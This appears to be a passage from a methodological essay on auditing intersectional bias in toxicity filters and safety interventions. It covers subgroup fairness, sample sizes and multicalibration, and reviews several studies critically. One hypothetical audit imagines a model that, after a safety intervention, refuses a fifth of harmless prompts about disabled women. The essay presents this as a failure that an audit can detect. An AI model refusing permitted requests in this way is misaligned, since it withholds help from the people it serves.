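Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Perspective's difference is about one mention out of 5,292. The Hatebase and FastText figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, and rounding four numbers could alone produce a difference of 0.2. The Shutterstock result depends on the scale, since the loss was half a point below the sum but almost exactly equal to the product.

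The result for profanity-check is firmer, with a difference of about seven standard errors if we treat every mention in the five samples as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because one page can mention the same person many times, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Pornography may be part of the reason, because pornographic actors topped the flagged occupations for Western women but were not in the top five for post-colonial women. That difference would raise the loss for Western women and therefore the prediction for post-colonial women. If so, the filter removed an unusually large amount of text about one occupation that was more common among the Western women in the flagged text, and did not give post-colonial women any special protection.

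Checking one attribute at a time can mislead. The Wikipedia quality classifier removed 11.2% of mentions of post-colonial women, the lowest share of the four groups defined by origin and gender, and 17.2% of mentions of post-colonial men, the highest. An auditor who looked only at origin would miss this difference and conclude that post-colonial people fared worse than Westerners, because the classifier removed 15.7% of mentions of post-colonial people overall and 14.6% of mentions of Westerners.

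### Disability, gender and caste in hiring

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring harmful output. They asked six models to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a job candidate. The candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. The models wrote 2,820 conversations, covering 47 profiles and two jobs (teacher and software developer).

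GPT-5 then checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm. Five concern disability, such as treating a candidate as helpless. The other three can affect any marginalized group:

- Tokenism values a candidate mainly for the employer's diversity goals.
- "Inspiration porn" presents someone as inspiring because of their identity.
- Superhumanization credits someone with extraordinary abilities because of it, as when a model suggested that an autistic developer might write code without bugs.

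At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. The 99.7% is partly a result of the study's design, because the prompt named the disability and asked for an elaborate discussion, and a harm counted even if one manager only hinted at it and the other objected. It therefore doesn't mean that almost every conversation was hostile.

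The most striking figure in the paper is a 58-fold rise in harm, specifically tokenism, for disabled candidates. The rise is real and large, but the multiple is a poor measure of its size because the baseline is tiny. No rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for candidates with no stated identity was at most 1.7%, or one of the 60 baseline conversations. Tokenism rose by another 51% when the profiles also included a marginalized gender and caste, so the rate for disability alone was at most about 66%. A 58-fold rise to 66% would have to start from 1.1%, which is less than one conversation in 60. The baseline was therefore probably zero, and the multiple probably depends on a small number used in its place.

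Phutane and colleagues also conclude that harms at intersections are "not simply additive but compounded". They didn't compare the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects, but their published results allow a rough check. The table shows how the average for the three general harms changed, relative to disabled candidates with no stated gender or caste. In the table, "gender" refers to women and transgender people, and "caste" refers to Dalits.

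| Model | Gender added | Caste added | Sum of the two | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | −9% | −9% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1 | −4% | −4% | −8% | +15% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7% | +13% | +6% | +30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8% | −17% | −25% | +38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | +33% | +23% | +56% | +53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +20% | −10% | +9% | +51% |

The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects in five of the six models. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, adding gender or caste alone reduced harm, but adding both increased it by 38%. These results are the best evidence for compounding in these studies, and the usual comparison with each group alone would not have established compounding.

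The averages for each kind of harm are less consistent. When both were added, inspiration porn rose by 51%, compared with 1% for the sum of the separate changes. But tokenism rose by 51%, less than the sum of 66%, and superhumanization rose by 10%, less than the sum of 28%. These averages are also hard to reconcile with the results by model. Adding caste raised tokenism by 42% and superhumanization by 20% on average, yet the combined score for the three harms fell in four of the six models.

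The increase in harm is unlikely to come entirely from longer lists of identities giving the imaginary managers more to talk about, because adding dominant identities, such as male and Brahmin, raised harm by only 6%. Prompts that mentioned caste also placed the job in India, so some of the apparent effect of caste may come from the country.

The check covers gender and caste only among disabled candidates. The study had no profiles of women without a disability, so it can't show whether disabled women face more than the sum of bias against women and bias against disabled people. The five harms specific to disability were also so common once a profile mentioned a disability that gender and caste could not have increased them much.

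Perspective, Detoxify and the moderation services from OpenAI and Microsoft flagged none of the conversations. A developer who used these tools to compare disabled Dalit women with other candidates would have measured zero toxicity for everyone, before and after any intervention. Some of the conversations probably shouldn't be flagged, since discussing a screen reader isn't hate. But the tools also missed conversations that included doubts about whether a blind Dalit woman could cope with daily work.

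### Race, gender and class in BBQ

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B on two parts of BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. One part combines race with gender, and the other combines race with social class, usually indicated by a person's job.

On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", every model except Llama 3 was right at least 99% of the time for race and gender and 82% to 91% of the time for race and class. Llama 3 was right 24% of the time for race and gender and 46% for race and class. A smaller test repeated each question 20 times and included 112 ambiguous questions that implied something bad, such as who was trying to buy drugs. Llama 3 gave a stereotypical wrong answer to every one of these at least once, while Claude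 never gave one.

When the text did contain the answer, all six models were less accurate on questions about race and class if the right answer went against a stereotype (58% to 67%) than if it fit the stereotype (72% to 80%). For example, a model might name a Latino taxi driver as the thief even though the text said the police had arrested a White dentist.

The paper reports the opposite for race and gender in five of the six models, with accuracy of 94% to 99% on questions that went against a stereotype. This result is doubtful because, for all six models, the accuracy on these questions is identical to two decimal places to a separate bias score calculated with a different formula, so one column may be a copy of the other.

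The bias scores are also hard to interpret. They run from −1 to 1, and the five models' scores of 0.94 to 0.99 mean that at least 97% of the people they named fit the stereotype. But a model that answered every question correctly would score zero if the right answers fit stereotypes as often as they contradicted them. Because these models were right 84% to 93% of the time, their high scores imply that nearly all the right answers were stereotypical, which makes the scores weak evidence of prejudice.

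Another of the paper's measures makes differences between intersections look small. It takes the gap between each intersection's rate of favorable answers and the overall rate, multiplies it by that intersection's share of the data, and reports the largest result. All the values were between 0 and 0.03. But with 20 equally common intersections, a gap of 40 percentage points for one of them would produce a value of only 0.02.

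The study also can't show whether the effects of two attributes add up or interact. Boufaied and colleagues kept only questions about two people who differ in both attributes, such as a Black man and a White woman. If a model favors the White woman, the reason could be race, gender or the combination. Testing whether the effects add up also requires questions about two women of different races, or about a man and a woman of the same race. BBQ contains such questions, but the researchers removed them to study intersections.

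## How can an audit search every subgroup?

An auditor who suspects a problem with hate about Muslim women can test that intersection directly. But nobody can suspect every combination in advance, and a large failure at an intersection can leave no trace in the results for single groups. Suppose a moderation filter checks equal numbers of hateful texts about four groups and catches these shares:

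| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Non-Muslims | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The filter catches 70% of the hate about women, and the same share for men, Muslims and non-Muslims, but only 50% of the hate about Muslim women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) name this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, a classifier gives a positive label only to Black men and White women. Half of each race and half of each gender get the label, so the classifier looks fair when race and gender are checked separately.

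The failure is invisible here only because the four cells are the same size. If only 10% of the texts were about Muslims, the filter would catch 86% of the hate about women and 54% of the hate about men, and an auditor would notice the gap. Such failures are therefore probably seldom hidden completely, but they can be partly hidden without any special arrangement of the numbers.

### Share times gap

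Kearns and colleagues propose a standard now known as rich subgroup fairness. For each subgroup g, it multiplies two numbers:

unfairness(g) = α(g) × β(g)

Here α(g) is the subgroup's share of the data, and β(g) is the gap between the subgroup's error rate and the overall error rate. A classifier passes if no subgroup's unfairness exceeds a limit γ, which the auditor chooses. In the table, Muslim women make up 25% of the texts and the gap is 20 points, so their unfairness is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. For women as a whole it is zero. (If the data also contain harmless texts, an audit of missed hate counts only the hateful texts about g in α, as a share of all texts.)

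The standard can't cover every conceivable subgroup. The texts that a filter gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%, so only a perfect filter would pass. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups that a simple rule can describe. One kind of rule is a combination of attributes, such as "Muslim and female". Another gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total exceeds a threshold. This rule also picks out Muslim women if "Muslim" and "female" each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5.

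Content moderation already used rules of this kind. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech policy, which protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes, such as Black women.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups. A rule can require, exclude or ignore each of ToxiGen's 13 groups, which gives about 1.6 million possible rules. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) counted 56 million subgroups in a census dataset with 12 protected attributes, most of which have more than two values.

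### Turning the search into a prediction problem

If a filter treats a subgroup differently, knowing whether a text is about that subgroup helps predict whether the filter caught it. Suppose the filter catches 50% of all hateful texts, but only 30% of those about a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the data, and therefore 55% of the rest. Someone who guesses "missed" for every text about the subgroup and "caught" for every other text will be right 58% of the time (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55%). Without knowing which texts are about the subgroup, they could do no better than 50%.

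The extra accuracy of 8 points is exactly twice the subgroup's unfairness, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The same holds for any subgroup when the filter catches half of the texts, so the rule that best predicts the filter's decisions also identifies the subgroup with the greatest unfairness. An auditor can therefore search by training a second classifier to predict whether the filter caught a text, using only the groups the text is about.

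Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and this kind of learning are equally hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always find the best rule in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows, even if the rules are simple combinations of attributes. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often find good rules in real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression, one of the simplest of these methods.

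This shortcut can miss unfairness at intersections. In the table above, neither religion nor gender predicts anything by itself, so a linear regression on the two attributes would give both a coefficient of zero. The auditor would find no unfair subgroup, even though the standard is meant to address this situation.

The shortcut also misses unfairness in real data, which are rarely so symmetrical. Němeček and colleagues searched five census datasets with mixed-integer optimization, a method that can prove it has found the best solution if it runs long enough. They consistently found subgroups with notably more unfairness than Kearns and colleagues' software had found, and five minutes of searching could be enough. A classifier that passes the faster audit may therefore still break the limit.

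In an audit of hate, a computer can usually check every pair and every combination of three groups one by one, because thirteen groups form only 78 pairs and 286 combinations of three. Learning methods become necessary when prompts also vary in many other ways, such as language, country, age and topic.

### A game between two programs

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner proposes a classifier with as few errors as possible. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness and, if that unfairness exceeds γ, adds a penalty for the subgroup. The Learner then trains again with the penalty, which gives more weight to mistakes about the subgroup if its error rate was above average.

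For the filter in the table, the Auditor might first pick Muslim women. The Learner would respond by catching more hate about them, but it might then miss more about Muslim men, and the Auditor might pick them next. To prevent an endless cycle, each program responds to the average of the other's past moves instead of only the latest one. The final filter is a mixture of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each text.

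With perfect learning methods, one version of the game provably comes close, in a manageable number of rounds, to the most accurate classifier that respects the limit. Kearns and colleagues used a simpler and faster version in their experiments, but it guarantees this only in the long run.

### Four datasets

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the game on four datasets. The researchers measured false positives, such as wrongly predicting that a community has a lot of violent crime. They compared the results with those of an older algorithm that equalizes error rates only across single attributes.

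| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Did fairness on single attributes extend to subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime in a US community | 18 | Partly |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Almost completely |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | Partly |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | No |

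Checking single attributes was therefore enough in only one of the four datasets. The number of attributes doesn't explain why, since Adult has even fewer than Law School.

In the Communities and Crime data, the game reduced the greatest unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a subgroup with 10% of the data, that means a gap of less than 5 points instead of 26. The share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 16%, which is a third more mistakes, though Kearns and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as mild. In the Student data, the game removed all the measured unfairness and lowered accuracy by about two points, while the older algorithm lowered accuracy by more than three points and still left some unfairness.

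The game didn't always stabilize. On the Adult data, error and unfairness were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, although some of the classifiers it had produced by then balanced the two well.

Because the search relied on regression, the researchers also checked one case by brute force. They used only two attributes of each community, its percentages of White and Black residents, and calculated the unfairness of 400 subgroups. Before the game, 61% of these had an unfairness above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, none exceeded 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes, but Němeček and colleagues' results suggest less confidence with more attributes.

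All these results come from the same records that the programs trained on, so they don't show how fair the classifiers would be on new data. Classifiers that Němeček and colleagues trained with their own method kept almost exactly to the unfairness limit on the training data. On new data, their unfairness was slightly above the limit, though mostly less than one and a half times the limit. None of the datasets contains text. The study shows that hidden subgroup failures occur in practice and that developers can reduce them, but it gives no estimate of how common they are in safety interventions.

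### An audit for safety interventions

Nobody appears to have used this search to measure how a safety intervention affects a language model. The following design is hypothetical. It is based on Kearns and colleagues' definition, and its numbers are invented.

The auditor writes prompts and labels each with every group it mentions. ToxiGen's labels wouldn't be enough, because it gives each prompt only one. The model answers each prompt before and after the intervention, and a classifier or a person marks both answers as toxic or not. A prompt scores 1 if only the earlier answer was toxic, −1 if only the later one was, and 0 if both got the same mark. The average score in a subgroup is its toxicity reduction. The auditor then multiplies each subgroup's share of the prompts by the gap between its reduction and the overall one, and looks for the subgroup with the largest result.

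Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 prompts about women, Muslims and disabled people, and 20% of the answers about every group are toxic before the intervention. The auditor also sends 1,000 harmless prompts, distributed across the groups in the same way, and counts refusals. The model refuses none of these before the intervention. The groups in the table overlap, so the row for women includes Muslim women and disabled women.

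| Prompts about | Number of each kind | Toxic answers, before → after | Reduction in points | Unfairness | Harmless prompts refused after | Unfairness of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 100 → 42 | 11.6 | 0.004 | 6.0% | 0.005 |
| Muslims | 400 | 80 → 36 | 11.0 | 0.006 | 4.0% | 0.004 |
| Disabled people | 300 | 60 → 22 | 12.7 | 0.001 | 9.3% | 0.013 |
| Muslim women | 100 | 20 → 18 | 2.0 | 0.010 | 4.0% | 0.001 |
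| Disabled women | 100 | 20 → 6 | 14.0 | 0.002 | 20.0% | 0.015 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 200 → 76 | 12.4 | – | 5.0% | – |

For each of the three groups, the reduction is within 1.4 points of the average, so a report on single groups would look reassuring. The search identifies Muslim women as a subgroup for whom toxicity barely fell. The unfairness for this subgroup is 0.1 × 0.104, or about 0.010.

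Disabled women had one of the largest toxicity reductions, but the model now refuses a fifth of harmless prompts about them. It may have become less toxic about disabled women partly by refusing to discuss them. An auditor who ran only the toxicity test would have concluded that they were among the groups that benefited most.

The search finds the subgroup furthest from the average. It doesn't establish an interaction effect, which requires the additive test Rahul and colleagues developed.

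The search might also flag a group whose toxicity fell from 5% to 1.9%, because that is a drop of only 3.1 points, even though it is the same 62% reduction as the average. The auditor can avoid this by calculating how many toxic answers would remain in each group if its toxicity had fallen by 62%, and searching for the group that exceeds that number by the most. In the example, 7.6 toxic answers about Muslim women would have remained, but 18 did. The excess of 10.4 answers per 1,000 prompts again gives 0.010, because all groups in the example started at the same rate. For the group that went from 5% to 1.9%, the excess is zero.

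Looking only at prompts that got a toxic answer before the intervention, and counting how many now get a harmless one, can overstate the intervention's effect because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If a prompt gets a toxic answer half the time, a useless intervention will seem to fix it half the time.

The result for Muslim women might also be due to chance. If answers before and after the intervention are independent, the reduction for Muslim women differs from everyone else's by only about two standard errors. That would be moderately good evidence if the auditor had planned to test Muslim women from the start, but three groups allow up to 26 combinations, and the search picked the most extreme. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest splitting the data when there are too many possible subgroups to test. The auditor searches one half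 for suspicious subgroups and tests only those on the other half.

An auditor can search for subgroups with a model that predicts the reduction for each prompt, but should then measure each subgroup's reduction by counting toxic answers in the second half. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found that averaging such predictions over a group may not give the group's true effect, even when the predictions come from a randomized experiment and a well-specified model.

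### Groups too small to fail

The main objection to rich subgroup fairness is that it gives small groups almost no protection. If a subgroup makes up 0.5% of the data and the filter's miss rate for it is 40 points above average, its unfairness is only 0.002, well under the 0.005 that counted as a success in Communities and Crime.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this lowers the standard for the people a fairness standard should protect, because disadvantaged groups are often rare in data. With a limit of 0.01, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data, right about everyone else, and still pass.

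They also object that the measure can discourage developers from collecting more data. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group with 1% of the data. Its unfairness is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the unfairness doubles to 0.014, though the classifier treats the group no worse than before. Under a limit of 0.01, the classifier would pass before the new data was collected and fail afterward. (The paper prints the larger share as 20%, which would give 0.14.) In an experiment, Himmelreich and colleagues found that the measure did seem to discourage further data collection.

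Kearns and colleagues weight unfairness by subgroup size because an error rate based on five texts is mostly noise, and without some allowance for size, nearly every classifier would fail because of some tiny subgroup. Weighting also keeps the amount of data manageable, because the sample needed to estimate the weighted unfairness of every combination grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that without weighting, a test for the largest gap on randomly drawn data needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups, which doubles with each extra yes-or-no attribute.

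The objection is strong for found data, such as web pages that a filter might remove, but much weaker for an audit with prompts, because the auditor decides how many to write about each group. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the auditor set each group's weight, and equal weights give every group the same guarantee. If each of the 78 pairs of ToxiGen groups gets the same number of prompts, each pair has 1.3% of the data, and ranking pairs by unfairness gives the same order as ranking them by gap.

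The limit has to change too. When each subgroup has a 1.3% share, a gap of 10 points gives an unfairness of only 0.0013, so an auditor who kept a limit of 0.005 would tolerate gaps of up to 39 points. With equal shares, it is simpler to drop the weighting and set a limit on the gap itself. An average over prompts with equal shares no longer describes what users typically see, so a developer would have to estimate that separately.

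Monteiro Paes and colleagues also propose a test that needs less data because it measures the average gap among the worst-off groups instead of the single largest gap. If the auditor can sample each group separately, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of groups. However, the average can understate the problem when the intervention fails only one group. If one of the 78 pairs has a gap of 40 points and the others have none, the average gap over the worst eight pairs is only about 5 points.

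### Bounds that hold for every group

An auditor can also answer the objection with confidence bounds. A small group then gets a wide interval instead of a small score, which shows that the data are insufficient.

Ordinary 95% intervals aren't good enough here, because with 78 of them about four would miss the true value by chance. Cherian and Candès construct bounds that are all correct at once with 95% probability, at least in large samples:

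1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap for every subgroup.
2. Record the largest change in any subgroup's gap, after scaling the changes to allow for group size.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded changes stay below.
4. Use that value to set the width of every subgroup's bounds.

The method accounts for overlaps between subgroups, such as women and Muslim women, because each resampled text counts toward every subgroup it belongs to. The usual correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, ignores these overlaps and is often stricter than necessary.

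The subgroup with 0.5% of the data and a gap of 40 points would have 100 texts in a test of 20,000. Even with bounds of 17 points on either side, the failure would be clear. In a test of 1,000 texts, the subgroup would have only five, and the bounds would be too wide to show whether the filter fails this group or protects it.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying that a group is safe and flagging a possible problem. They require all certificates to be correct at once, because a false one can leave people unprotected. For flags, they only limit the expected share that are wrong, for example to 10%, because a false flag mostly leads to some extra checking.

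Cherian and Candès tested the flagging method on data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had shown that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. They checked intersections of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the problem was concentrated among the young, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

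A very small group may need a different kind of interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, where the standard test is unreliable.

The auditor must still decide whether to presume a model fair or unfair when the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who considers it unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group. Suppose a filter must catch at least 70% of the hate about each group, and the test set has 40 hateful texts about Muslim women. A filter that catches 60% of them passes the optimist's test, because its true rate could plausibly be as high as 73%. A filter that catches 80% fails the pessimist's test, because its true rate could be just under 70%.

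The pessimist's test seems more appropriate for a developer who wants to claim equal protection, because it gives the developer a reason to test more texts about small groups. Under the optimist's test, a developer can pass by testing very few of them.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model resists 50% of hateful requests about one group and 40% of those about another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

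n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

requests per group, or about 390 with a slightly more exact formula. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this type of calculation.

An auditor who compares all 13 ToxiGen groups with one another makes 78 comparisons. If the groups don't differ and the tests are independent, a 5% significance threshold gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 78 lowers that chance to about 5%, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.41, so the audit needs about 890 requests per group, or 11,600 in total.

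Testing the 78 intersections of two groups takes more prompts because each intersection needs its own. At 890 each, they would take about 69,000. The auditor can cut this by almost half by comparing each intersection with the average of all the others, which is known much more precisely than the rate for any one of them. Telling a rate of 40% from an average of 50% then takes about 450 prompts per intersection, or 35,000 in total. MiJaBench is larger than that, so an audit of this size is realistic.

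Adding the 286 combinations of three groups would raise the number of prompts needed for a direct comparison from 890 to about 1,070 per intersection. The total would rise to about 390,000 prompts, mostly because there would be more intersections to test. The correction for multiple tests accounts for only a small part of the increase.

An audit needs fewer prompts to detect larger failures. Suppose an intervention lowers toxicity from 10% to 4% on average but leaves it at 10% for Muslim women. An auditor would need roughly 110 prompts about Muslim women to detect this failure in a single planned test, and roughly 240 when testing all 78 intersections. With the 40 texts in the earlier example, the auditor would probably miss it.

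*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analyzing the difference for each question. The same approach works for one model before and after an intervention, or for two groups if the prompts differ only in the group's name. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about half as many prompts as an unpaired comparison would, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out.

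Reusing material can also make a sample look larger than it is. Ten rewordings of one hateful sentence provide much less information than ten unrelated sentences. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. An auditor who made that mistake would need nine times as much data to get the precision they thought they had.

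Extra answers to the same prompt make an estimated failure rate more precise, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, collecting four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the estimate. By the same formula, 25 answers, the number Gehman and colleagues used, cut it by 64%, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Beyond about four answers, an auditor gains more from writing new prompts.

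These sample sizes assume that the toxicity labels are right. If the classifier misses more of the toxic text about Muslim women than about other groups, a larger sample could make the auditor more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. Before blaming the intervention, the auditor should have people label some of the answers about each flagged subgroup and a comparison sample about other groups.

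## Does a toxicity score mean the same for every group?

A toxicity score of 0.8 is a probability only if about 80% of the texts with that score are toxic. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates in this way. It can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular group, so the same score can mean that a text is very likely toxic for one group but about as likely to be toxic as not for another.

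Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 1,000 texts, 800 about group A and 200 about group B. The toxic texts include 640 (80%) of those about A but only 100 (50%) of those about B. A platform blocks everything above 0.7 because it accepts up to three harmless texts in every ten it blocks. Two in ten of the blocked texts about A are harmless, which is within the limit, but five in ten of those about B are. Checking all 1,000 texts together would show that 74% are toxic, only six points below the 80% that the score implies.

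If the classifier gave the 200 texts about B a score of 0.5 instead, the filter would let through all of them, 100 harmless and 100 toxic. Correcting the score would end the over-blocking, but distinguishing the harmless texts from the toxic ones would take a better classifier.

### A definition for overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family, and the groups may overlap. If f(x) is the score of text x, and y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, perfect multicalibration means that

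P(y = 1 | f(x) = v, x is about g) = v

for every group g in the family and every score v. The practical version allows an error α. Within each group, the auditor may set aside up to a share α of the texts. Among the rest, at every score level, the share of toxic texts may differ from the score by at most α. With α = 0.05, between 75% and 85% of the texts about Muslim women that score 0.8 must be toxic.

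The family can be a short list of groups or, as in rich subgroup fairness, every group that a simple rule can describe.

### Repairing the scores

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes scores multicalibrated. It needs texts that people have labeled as toxic or harmless.

1. Divide the scores into bands, for example ten bands that are each 0.1 wide.
2. For each group and band, compare the average score with the share of texts that are toxic.
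3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every text in that group and band.
4. Check every group again, since a correction for one group can disturb another, and stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose 300 texts each have a toxicity score of 0.8: 100 about Muslim women, 100 about Muslim men and 100 about non-Muslim women. Half of the texts about Muslim women are toxic, compared with 80% of the other texts. The family of groups contains only "Muslims" and "women".

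| Correction | Muslim women | Muslim men | Non-Muslim women | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 |
| Muslims scored 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| Women scored 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.25 |
| Muslims scored 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The first correction improves the scores for Muslim women but worsens those for Muslim men. The third correction fixes that, and all the scores are then right.

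The last column shows why the algorithm always stops. It adds up, over all the texts, the squared difference between a text's score and its true chance of being toxic. Moving n texts by the distance d to their correct average lowers this sum by n·d². The first correction moved 200 texts by 0.15, so the sum fell by 4.5. The sum can't start higher than the number of texts or fall below zero, and the algorithm skips tiny corrections and tiny sets of texts, so it must run out of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α³λγ), where λ is the width of a band and γ is the smallest group's share of the data. With α and λ at 0.1 and a smallest group of 1%, the bound is on the order of a million. This is a worst case, but halving the smallest group's share doubles it.

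In this example, the algorithm corrected the scores for Muslim women although nobody had listed them as a group. But if too-high and too-low scores cancel out within every listed group, the algorithm detects no error at its first check and corrects nothing. An auditor who cares about an intersection should therefore list it as a group.

### Comparing toxicity before and after

If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's toxicity rate. With an allowed error of α, the average can be off by at most 2α. Up to α comes from the texts that the auditor checks, and up to α from those set aside, whose scores could be completely wrong. An auditor could therefore compare a group's average score before and after an intervention without choosing a threshold for what counts as toxic.

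A classifier can have the right average score for a group and still miss the effect of an intervention. If 31% of the texts about a group were toxic, a classifier that gave every text a score of 0.31 would have the right average, but its average would still be 0.31 after an intervention that removed all the hate. A calibrated classifier does better as long as the intervention changes only how many texts get each score, and not how likely a text with a given score is to be toxic.

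An intervention can change what a toxicity score means for a group. Suppose it stops a model from using slurs about the group, but the model writes more hate in polite language instead, which the classifier scores as low as harmless text.

| 1,000 outputs about the group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scored 0.8 (of which toxic) | 300 (240) | 100 (80) |
| Texts scored 0.1 (of which toxic) | 700 (70) | 900 (225) |
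| Average score | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| True toxicity rate | 31% | 30.5% |

The scores were perfectly calibrated before the intervention. Afterward, 25% of the texts scored 0.1 were toxic instead of 10%, so the average score fell by almost half while the group faced nearly as much hate as before. If hate against another group really did disappear, both groups' scores could show the same improvement.

Calibration therefore has to hold for both sets of outputs. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that calibration is always relative to a population, and that the same scores usually can't be calibrated to different populations at once. They had 17 language models estimate facts such as a person's income from US census answers. Models tuned to follow instructions gave overconfident probabilities when they chose between fixed answers, and much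 better calibrated ones when asked to state a probability as a number. Toxicity is a different task, but researchers who replace Perspective with a language model should check for the same problem.

The safest approach is to have people label a new sample of outputs about each group after the intervention. An auditor who also has labels from before the intervention could compare the labeled rates directly and ignore the scores. The scores are still useful because they cover many more texts. The auditor can take the average score of all outputs about a group and add the average of label minus score in the labeled sample. If calibrated scores account for half of the variation in the labels, this method needs about half as many labels as using labels alone for the same precision.

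### Calibration errors on Civil Comments

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) measured a toxicity classifier's calibration for each group. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested on 20,000. Surana sorted comments into 15 bands by score and calculated the gap between the average score and the share of toxic comments in each band. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of comments in each band.

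The calibration error was only 0.013 overall and 0.010 for comments that mentioned no identity. For the eight identity groups, it was 0.029 to 0.134 higher than for comments that mentioned no identity. Surana also tried two training methods meant to treat groups more fairly. Reweighting gives rare kinds of comments more influence. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps shifting weight toward whichever group the classifier handles worst. The table shows the extra calibration error for six of the groups.

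| Comments that mention | Number | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Black people | 146 | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Muslims | 247 | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Jewish people | 83 | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
| Women | 566 | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |

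Much of the gap under standard training may be noise. The calibration error counts a band's average the same way whether it is too high or too low, so random differences add up instead of canceling out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier scored 55 of the 83 comments about Jewish people near zero and put two in each of the other 14 bands. By my arithmetic, if both comments in a band scored 0.5, the band would be 0% or 100% toxic half of the time.

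On average, such a classifier would show an error of about 0.09 on these comments, although its true error is zero. Surana measured 0.144.

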